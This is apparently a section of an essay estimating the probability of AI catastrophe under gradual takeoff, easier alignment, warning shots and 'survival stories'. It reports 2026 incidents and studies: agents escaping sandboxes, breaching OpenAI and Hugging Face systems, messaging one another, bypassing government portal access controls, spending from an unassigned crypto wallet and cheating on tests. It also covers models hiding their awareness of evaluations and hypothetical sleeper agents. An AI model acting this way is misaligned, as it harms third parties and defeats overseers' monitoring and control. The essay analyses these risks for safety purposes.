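| Weight on gradual takeoff | Risk within it 95% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 92.1% |
| 30% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 87.3% | 78.3% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 89.5% | 79.5% | 64.5% |
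| 70% | 96.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 50.7% |

The pessimist's ranges give an overall risk of about 93 to 99 percent, and the moderate's give about 51 to 87 percent. A pessimist can accept even the moderate's highest weight on gradual takeoff and remain nearly certain, provided the risk within gradual takeoff is at least 93 percent. The pessimist would then have to believe that years of alignment research, with the help of very capable AI, would save humanity at most about one time in fourteen. If the risk is only 60 percent, the pessimist can remain nearly certain only by giving gradual takeoff a weight of no more than about 10 percent, which is the bottom of the pessimist's range.

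## Weighing the view that alignment is easier than feared

A gradual takeoff gives people time to solve a hard problem. If alignment is easier than the pessimists fear, humanity could survive even a fast takeoff. But "alignment is easy" can mean three different things, and each leaves a different risk of catastrophe.

The boldest claim, often called alignment by default, is that ordinary training already gives AI systems safe goals and will keep doing so when they are superhuman. Bentham's Bulldog gives this a 70 percent chance. If it is true, even a fairly careless developer will probably build a safe system.

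A weaker claim is that today's training methods would fail, but better ones will work if people put in the effort. Someone has to find those methods in time, and every developer whose AI could be dangerous has to use them. Harms points out in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that companies in a race may not adopt a method that makes their AI slower or more expensive. Everyone could therefore still die even if good methods exist.

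Imperfect alignment may also be good enough. An AI's goals might differ from ours without giving it any reason to take over. Bentham's Bulldog argues that training will strongly discourage AIs from killing or disempowering people, even if it leaves smaller faults. But an AI that is fond of people but never lets them correct it would count as a catastrophe.

Mixing up these claims can distort an average risk estimate. Suppose someone gives alignment by default a weight of 10 percent and a risk of catastrophe of 8 percent. They give another 20 percent to futures in which only better methods work, and see a 70 percent chance that all the important developers use them in time. If the risk is 10 percent when they do and 90 percent when they don't, it averages 34 percent across those futures. The two cases together have a weight of 30 percent and a risk of about 25 percent. Using the 8 percent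 risk for both would overstate this person's overall chance of survival by about five percentage points.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an early attempt by an AI company to spread its belief over several levels of alignment difficulty. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to give answers that people rate highly. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

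Anthropic considered a wide range of scenarios plausible but did not say how likely each one was, so its list does not yield a probability of catastrophe. In its pessimistic scenarios, no method could ever work, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods would fail. Their position is closer to what Anthropic called a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continues.

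The company added a warning that matters for everything below: the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

Anthropic's assessments in 2026 have focused more on particular AI systems than on how hard alignment is overall. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model both its best-aligned so far and the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable system can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

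In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agreed with it.

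We can infer little from these ratings about which scenario we are in, because a system that cannot defeat humanity poses a low risk of catastrophe whether or not its goals are safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems before release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved".

### Whether friendly AI systems have safe goals

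Bentham's Bulldog's main evidence for alignment by default is that it seems to be happening. Developers reward behaviour that people like, and the resulting AI systems are, in his words, "nice and friendly".

Harms first disputes the observation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was hostile to some users. GPT-4o flattered people because OpenAI had trained it on their approval, and xAI's Grok has repeatedly behaved badly. Bentham's Bulldog conceded to Harms that the early systems were better described as lacking agency than as nice. Harms doesn't think even Claude, probably the best behaved, is aligned. He thinks today's AI systems mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong.

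AI systems now run commands, edit code and work in real software systems, so they have many more chances to do harm than a chatbot had. If they still mostly behave well, their weakness is a less convincing explanation than it used to be. But none of them could have taken over the world, so nobody has yet seen how an AI behaves when it could.

Harms also doubts that good behaviour in training reveals what an AI wants because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, drives other than helpfulness can produce the same behaviour. In their example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours.

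Bentham's Bulldog replies that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Harms agrees that this helps but doubts developers will foresee enough of those situations. Evolution did not prepare humans for condoms, and he says current training similarly includes almost nothing about technologies such as copied human minds that edit their own desires.

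He worries even about successful generalisation. If an AI can learn a general respect for human life from ordinary conversations, it can also learn a general desire for resources, since it usually does worse in training when it runs out of time or computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that training will teach only the lessons we want. It doesn't show which lesson the AI would follow when they conflict, but developers can partly test that.

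Harms also argues that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery. This is a weaker argument for doom. Training on approval can copy people's moral errors, but an AI that shares its makers' moral errors would not necessarily want to disempower them. The example is therefore stronger evidence against perfect alignment than against alignment good enough to avoid catastrophe.

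The two also disagree about what an AI's written reasoning reveals. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if ordinary training produced dangerous goals, AI systems would already have considered a takeover in their reasoning. Harms answers that training has never rewarded such thoughts, and that the AI systems he knew were seldom strategic enough to invent them. He expects the first such thoughts to sound benevolent, perhaps like a wish to reach more people so it can help them. If he is right, the absence of takeover thoughts so far is weak evidence of safe goals. It is also weak evidence if developers have trained AI systems to keep these thoughts out of their reasoning, so Bentham's Bulldog recommends not training on the reasoning at all.

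Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, defends the more modest hope in better methods. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he expresses a lot of sympathy for the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects the world to be very different by the time superintelligence is built, with researchers having used much more powerful AI and seen it do harmful things they never intended. He says the book barely argues that these differences won't matter.

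A commenter on his review compared this hope to getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Harms thinks using AI for alignment research is also hard because partial checks are not enough. If an untrustworthy contractor writes a bank's software and the bank verifies 90 percent of it, the money is not 90 percent safe. Both objections are reasons to expect more risk in futures where survival depends on new methods, but neither applies if ordinary training already works.

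### What the tests of 2026 measured

One of the most direct tests of whether AI systems respect limits comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave AI systems routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. The researchers had deliberately weakened these sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. The test covered 26 environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some instructions stressed urgency, but none told or permitted the AI to leave the sandbox.

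Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A stricter measure seems to count only cases where the AI had no good reason to think it was allowed to use what it found. That rate was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for the newest systems (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*).

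The improvement supports the view that developers can find a fault and greatly reduce it. Instructions that described the sandbox and required the AI to stop and report if it lacked access also cut attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent. An AI with a strong drive to escape would probably not give up so easily, unless it was hiding that drive.

The results do not show that the newest systems have safe goals. Without the extra rules, they still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. 杨 reports that Anthropic does not fully understand why the systems improved, though training on examples of respecting boundaries may have contributed. The company also warns that these rates do not measure how often the behavior occurs in real use.

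Mythos 5 shows how much a general test can miss. In June, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs. An optimist can point out that Anthropic sharply reduced a closely related fault within months, though a pessimist can answer that this is only possible with faults that people survive and notice.

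On the stricter measure, 杨 gives a rate of 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, about halfway between the rates for Mythos 5 and the newest systems. The steady fall suggests that modern training does not inevitably produce this kind of misbehaviour, which supports the expectation that better methods will work. But all these systems come from one company, and better methods protect people only if every developer of dangerous AI uses them.

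Ignoring a limit to finish a task is also very different from working against human control. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to that and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading AI systems. But tests can miss misbehaviour. For example, AISI treats its counts of cheating by AI systems as lower bounds because its monitor may not catch every case.

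### AI systems that suspect a test

These good results mean less if the AI suspected it was being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the system in 96 percent of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

An AI may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 instead of relying on its answers. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, and it correctly identified current safety tests as tests.

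An AI that notices it is being tested might still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic tries to train Claude to do this, but its published results don't establish how far it has succeeded. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier systems. Anthropic did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

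Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, in which an AI that can deceive people and recognise tests appears benign until its developer deploys it. This possibility weakens the evidence from a good test result. Suppose an AI with safe goals has a 90 percent chance of passing a test. An AI with dangerous goals has the same chance if it suspects a test, but only a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Someone starts with a 10 percent weight on alignment being easy, which in this example means that the AI has safe goals. If the AI passes, that weight rises to 20 percent if a dangerous AI wouldn't have suspected the test, but stays at 10 percent if it would have.

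| How often a dangerous AI would suspect the test | Chance that it passes | Weight on easy alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 20.0% |
| Half the time | 65% | 13.3% |
| 96% of the time | 88% | 10.2% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2. Suspecting a test is different from being sure of one, and even a dangerous AI might lack the foresight or self-control to behave well every time it was suspicious. Bad results can also mislead, since an AI that thinks a scenario is a game may break rules it would follow in real use. But as AI systems get better at recognising tests, passing one becomes weaker evidence unless researchers can show that suspicion doesn't affect behaviour.

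### The weights and risks each side can defend

This worldview should include only futures in which ordinary training is enough, or in which the necessary improvements take little enough money and effort that developers would adopt them anyway, so that no future is counted twice. If alignment takes years of difficult research, the chance of finishing it should be counted under gradual takeoff.

As a rough judgement, a pessimist can defend a 3 to 10 percent probability that alignment is easier than feared, and a 20 to 40 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. A moderate can defend a probability of 20 to 60 percent and a risk of 5 to 20 percent. Some risk remains even if alignment is easy, because one developer could make a disastrous mistake, someone could use an obedient AI to cause human extinction, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems that serve competing interests.

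The possibility that good behaviour is fake only weakens the evidence for easy alignment, so a pessimist who goes below 3 percent needs a further argument. Bentham's Bulldog is too confident in the other direction. His estimates imply a 91 percent chance that either ordinary training or better methods will work, but the tests cover only systems that could not take over, and many of those systems may have detected that they were being tested.

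The table shows the overall probability of catastrophe if the risk in all other futures is 99 percent.

| Weight on easier alignment | Risk within it 40% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 80.2% |
| 60% | 63.6% | 51.6% | 42.6% |

The pessimist's ranges give an overall risk of about 91 to 97 percent, and the moderate's give about 43 to 83 percent.

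At equal weight, the view that alignment is easier than feared lowers the average risk more than either of the other two hopeful worldviews, because catastrophe is least likely under it. Using the risks from the original worked example, someone who gives no weight to other hopeful worldviews can remain 95 percent sure of catastrophe only if they give this one a weight of at most 4.8 percent. The corresponding limits were about 7 percent for useful warning shots and about 10 percent for gradual takeoff.

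It is also harder here to defend near-certainty by arguing that catastrophe would happen anyway. A pessimist can give gradual takeoff a large weight and still expect catastrophe, on the grounds that people would waste the extra time. But to give easier alignment even a 20 percent weight, the pessimist would have to put the risk at 79 percent or more in a world where ordinary training or easy improvements are enough to make AI safe. Soares's argument that developers may run out of time has much less force when they have little left to do.

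Near-certainty therefore depends on giving easier alignment a very low weight, and the margin is small. Someone who gives that view a weight of 4 percent, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if it is true, is 95.6 percent sure of catastrophe overall. If they decide that the evidence from 2026, taken together, is one and a half times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is not, the weight rises to 5.9 percent and their overall estimate falls to 94.1 percent.

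## Weighing useful warning shots

If alignment is hard, humanity might still survive because an accident frightens people into slowing down. For a warning shot to have that effect, five things have to happen:

- An AI does serious harm, or comes close enough that the danger is obvious.
- Humanity survives with enough time left to act before a more dangerous system arrives.
- The people who could act find out.
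- They see the failure as a sign of what more capable AI might do, and not just as one faulty product.
- They respond strongly enough, and keep it up.

The last condition needs a definition that doesn't assume survival. A reasonable definition is that all the leading developers hold back more capable systems for at least a year, by agreement or because governments make them. Catastrophe could still follow, and the estimate of risk under this worldview should include that chance.

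### Two lessons from COVID-19

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander takes some hope from the pandemic. He thinks it showed that people never react appropriately, but can swing very quickly from underreacting to overreacting. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's advice to have a plan and wait for a crisis, because people in a crisis will follow whoever has a plan. An overreaction might help, since a response too large for a small accident could be about right for the underlying danger.

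Soares drew the opposite lesson. In early 2021 he urged people worried about AI to work on government policy towards dangerous biology, as practice for AI policy. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. He thought only a handful of researchers had much interest in continuing it, while enormous commercial interests favour building AI. By 2022, he judged that these efforts had achieved almost nothing. If governments could not manage this easier task after millions of deaths, he saw little reason to expect them to manage AI.

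*Will there be warning shots?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares found in August 2025 that gain-of-function research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

The pandemic supports both lessons. In early 2020, many governments went from playing down the virus to closing schools and borders within weeks, so the swing Alexander describes is real. But most of that effort went into ending that pandemic rather than preventing the next one, and it declined as the emergency eased. A warning about AI is useful only if people keep acting on it after the immediate harm is over.

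The analogy is weaker in other ways. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused COVID, so it was an ambiguous warning about laboratories, whereas an AI failure usually leaves records that show what the system did. Governments have also acted on some dangers in time, for example by helping to fix the Y2K computer bug and to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991. But neither effort required anyone to give up a technology worth trillions of dollars.

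Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that partly supports the other side. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence research, but only if those politicians have prepared for it. They therefore agree with Alexander that having a plan ready matters, but they are less willing to count on a crisis arriving in time for the plan to be used.

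### AI systems that avoid visible failure

In Alexander's pessimistic case, a clear warning may never come, because sleeper agents gain nothing from an obvious failure. People would catch the systems too stupid to hide their faults and miss the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that any disaster humanity survives will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, which makes it easy to misread. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might argue they need to build better AI for defence. Warnings may also arrive gradually, with each escape attempt only a little worse than the last and therefore not newsworthy.

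AI systems failed visibly in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of them could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the systems were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They left one another messages, shared what they found, and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for a way to cheat on test questions that no OpenAI system had ever answered correctly.

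These systems were capable enough to break into two companies but did not behave like patient sleeper agents. That is evidence against the prediction that people waiting for a visible failure will never see one, but it is little evidence about whether patient deceivers also exist, because they would not show up in the record.

The incident is less encouraging about whether people notice in time. Alexander had hoped that people would see AI systems discussing a revolt and react. At OpenAI, an agent left the first message for others on May 12, and an internal team saw some of the messages in late May but did not stop the conversation. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the messages, and the company uncovered the wider activity only after an alert on July 19, about seven weeks after the internal team had seen part of it.

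*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. The company had typically discovered or disclosed them months after they happened. In one case, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it.

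In June, an OpenAI agent also bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities learned of this only in September and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records.

Outside researchers revealed at least one episode when they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the matter (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Such episodes may also become harder to notice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests showed a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its newer system, Astra, can reveal about misbehaviour.

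### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first slowdown in August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest systems intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which systems at or above a certain capability level use tools. OpenAI estimated that this increases the compute needed to run the monitored systems by about 20 percent.

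Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. Its systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests, but the company argued that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports.

On September 20, another OpenAI research system found a gap in its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. This time an alarm went off within 15 minutes, a great improvement on the summer, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown still failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

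OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable systems until October 1. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Some changes outlasted the pause. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training without live internet access.

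Anthropic made a narrower change in October. It disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension closes one route to harm without pausing training, but it is unclear how long it will last.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all its work had stopped on those days, it would have lost only about 7 percent of a year. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has been progressing nearly twice as fast as it did before. The warnings delayed one company somewhat, but there is no sign that they slowed the field as a whole.

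Some of the people closest to the technology think these measures are inadequate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal systems can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep such systems internal, offer narrower products, or stop training more powerful ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026).

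OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a system internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The report's two dozen sources are not a survey, so they don't show how common the fear is. But the report suggests that many insiders have read the warnings much as a pessimist would want them to. The companies' replies allow for a stronger response but don't commit either company to one.

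### What governments changed

The incidents led to much political activity. The Hugging Face breach prompted a Senate investigation, and by August members of Congress were pushing harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House in late September. The federal government also had a voluntary process for reviewing new AI systems, but it had not published the details when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) appeared.

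Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. The article also described strong AI legislation as much more likely after the election, though a law would still need Trump's signature. Two weeks after the election, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

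None of these steps limits the capability of the AI that companies may train, so the political response has not yet slowed development. One legal obstacle has even grown. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and OpenAI's backed him, they helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to produce less can break competition law, so a joint pause may need a government's permission.

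The plan Alexander hoped somebody would have ready is only partly written. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to help pace development, but postponed its concrete proposals. The detailed part of that document is about giving advanced AI to people who defend computer networks. This is close to the reaction Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, in which an accident becomes a reason to build more AI for defence. But OpenAI also called the July incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares might not have expected from a developer.

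### From a response to a sufficient one

The events of 2026 refute the claim that institutions will simply ignore warnings, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions will do enough. Suppose someone thought a grave AI failure had a 25 percent chance of leading to a strong and lasting response. Suppose they also thought brief pauses and hearings after milder incidents were 75 percent likely if institutions are capable of such a response, and 50 percent likely if they are not. Seeing those pauses and hearings should raise their estimate to 33 percent. If the milder incidents had produced no reaction, it should have fallen to 14 percent.

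Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, so the modest reaction does not show how people would respond to a disaster. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to the size of the response. September 11 killed about 3,000 people and led to two long wars, while COVID killed millions and did not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research.

The next table gives an illustrative probability for each of the five conditions, assuming that alignment is hard and that the conditions listed above it have been met.

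| Condition | A pessimist | A moderate |
|---|---|---|
| A grave failure occurs | 50% | 80% |
| Humanity survives it with time to act | 60% | 85% |
| The right people notice | 80% | 95% |
| They read it correctly | 60% | 75% |
| They respond strongly and keep it up | 25% | 50% |
| All five | 3.6% | 24.2% |

If the pessimist is 95 percent sure that alignment is hard and the moderate is 70 percent sure, the weights are about 3 and 17 percent. People can get more than one warning, which raises these figures. Three independent warnings, each with a 10 percent chance of being useful, give a 27 percent chance that at least one is. But people who waste the first warning are more likely to waste the next, so extra warnings help less than this calculation suggests.

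Allowing for that, a pessimist could defensibly give useful warning shots a weight of 2 to 8 percent and put the risk of catastrophe after one at 50 to 80 percent. For a moderate, the ranges are 10 to 30 percent and 20 to 50 percent. The risk could remain high after a useful warning because a year's delay may be far too short to solve a hard problem, and companies could then resume with the same methods. But a pessimist who wants a worldwide halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can hardly argue that a long and well-enforced one would be useless, so they have to justify their pessimism by giving that outcome a low weight.

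With a 99 percent risk in every other future, the overall probability of catastrophe is:

| Weight on useful warning shots | Risk within it 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| 8% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| 30% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 75.3% |

The pessimist's ranges give 95.1 to 98.6 percent, so a pessimist does not have to give up near-certainty because of this worldview alone. The moderate's ranges give about 75 to 94 percent.

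Because these futures are nearly all gradual takeoffs, their weight should come out of that worldview. If a pessimist gives gradual takeoff a 30 percent weight and an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, moving 8 of those 30 points to useful warnings with a 50 percent risk leaves the overall probability of catastrophe at 93.3 percent. Taking the 8 points from the pessimistic worldview instead would wrongly lower it to 89.4 percent.

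## Whether hope must say how it succeeds

Hopes based on gradual takeoff, easier alignment or useful warning shots each include some account of how humanity survives. Many people instead expect that something will prevent catastrophe, perhaps because people have managed without a clear plan before, but can't say what it will be. A pessimist is likely to ask why anyone should give such a hope any weight.

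The question matters because of the unlisted remainder, the probability that none of the worldviews a person has considered is true. Near-certainty of doom leaves at most a 5 percent chance of survival. A remainder of 10 percent accounts for that entire 5 percent if humanity has an even chance of surviving when none of those worldviews is true. The same remainder adds little to the chance of survival if humanity is nearly as likely to die in that case as under the pessimistic worldview.

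### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from a two-step argument for doom: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is wrong, and they see two main ways each could be wrong.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
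- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The paper raises an obstacle to each way of avoiding catastrophe. AI is attracting large amounts of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may compete with humans for resources and resist attempts to control them.

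Oversight has to be almost perfect because the paper covers the next few thousand years, and small risks add up. For example, a risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 95 percent over 3,000 years. That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that developers who have a safe system will be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power, which is a reason to doubt that the risk would fall permanently.

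To get a probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that each story fails:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne then work out the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

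| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent can put the risk below 5 percent only by giving alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 percent of working if the plateaus fail.

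Multiplying the probabilities also magnifies disagreements. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, but ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower.

Even the pessimist in this table is far from near-certain of doom. For the probability of doom to reach 95 percent, the four stories would need an average chance of success of about 1.3 percent. Serious obstacles can easily show that a story's chance is below 90 percent, but it takes a much stronger argument to show that it is only about 1.3 percent.

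### Who has to explain

According to Cappelen and his co-authors, the focus on survival stories puts the burden of proof on sceptics of the risk. When the debate is about how AI might destroy humanity, sceptics can dismiss each scenario as speculative. Once they have to say how humanity survives, their own stories may be just as speculative.

In one of several replies published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung concludes from the framing that neither side in particular bears the burden of proof, so nobody may assume their own view is the default and wait for the others to refute it.

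Dung's version is easier to defend. Cappelen and his co-authors deliberately leave open how AI would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. This is reasonable, since a forecast can be sound without such details, but hopeful people can then also leave open how humanity would survive.

Svarc gives another reply in *Defending Alignment*, asking the pessimists for a mechanism that would lead to doom. Nation-states have long-term goals and often come into conflict, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A father may want some money and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he always wants more. Svarc suspects that the paper he is replying to assumes a default path to destruction, which alignment methods then have to block. He also notes that the negation of each survival story is a doom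 story, so a sceptic could use the same framework to make the pessimists explain how doom would happen.

In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that states keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, and that humans may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. They also say they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to work, and offered their obstacles only as reasons to lower its probability. Anyone using their paper to defend near-certainty would therefore need to add a good deal to it.

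Courts need a burden of proof because they must reach a verdict even when neither side has proved its case, but someone estimating a probability doesn't need one because they can choose a number in between. If nobody can describe how humanity would survive, that is evidence of doom only to the extent that someone would probably have found a good description if survival were likely. This can be strong evidence when the problem is familiar. If no engineer can explain what will hold a bridge up, it will probably fall. The lack of an explanation is weaker evidence for a technology whose final form nobody knows.

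Soares's comparison with Magnus Carlsen also supports the hopeful side, because a hopeful person can likewise expect humanity to cope without saying how. Humanity's record of surviving dangers gives this kind of hope some support, but not much, because none of those dangers involved an opponent more intelligent than humans.

A mechanism still helps, because it makes a hope testable. A worldview on which alignment is easy gives some probability to an AI passing an honesty test, so the result can raise or lower that worldview's weight. "Something will turn up" gives no definite probability to anything, so it gains weight mostly when the listed worldviews all predict badly. Suppose the listed worldviews gave some development an average probability of 5 percent, and someone guesses that it was 20 percent likely in the unlisted futures. If the development then happens, a 10 percent probability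 for the unlisted futures should grow to about 31 percent. The 20 percent figure is almost arbitrary, but a person whose list keeps failing ought to trust the list less.

Naming a story also helps people decide what to do. People who hope for a ban can prepare to use an accident to build support for it, while those who hope for a technical plateau don't need to do anything about doom. These are good reasons to look for a mechanism, but they don't justify giving zero weight to hopes that lack one.

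### Stories missing from the list

Dung's main criticism is that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. In this world, AI has not stopped improving, the systems don't share human goals, and humans don't oversee them in any ordinary sense. Humanity survives for roughly the same reason that no single person has destroyed it so far.

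Cappelen and his co-authors had already mentioned this case, along with some stranger ones. God, aliens or the creators of a simulation we live in might intervene, or humans might upload themselves and merge with AI. They treated most of these as special cases of oversight or alignment. Dung answers that a person's estimate accounts for a scenario only if they had it in mind when they chose the number. Someone who gives oversight 10 percent while picturing human inspectors has left out rival AI systems, even if the definition of oversight technically covers them.

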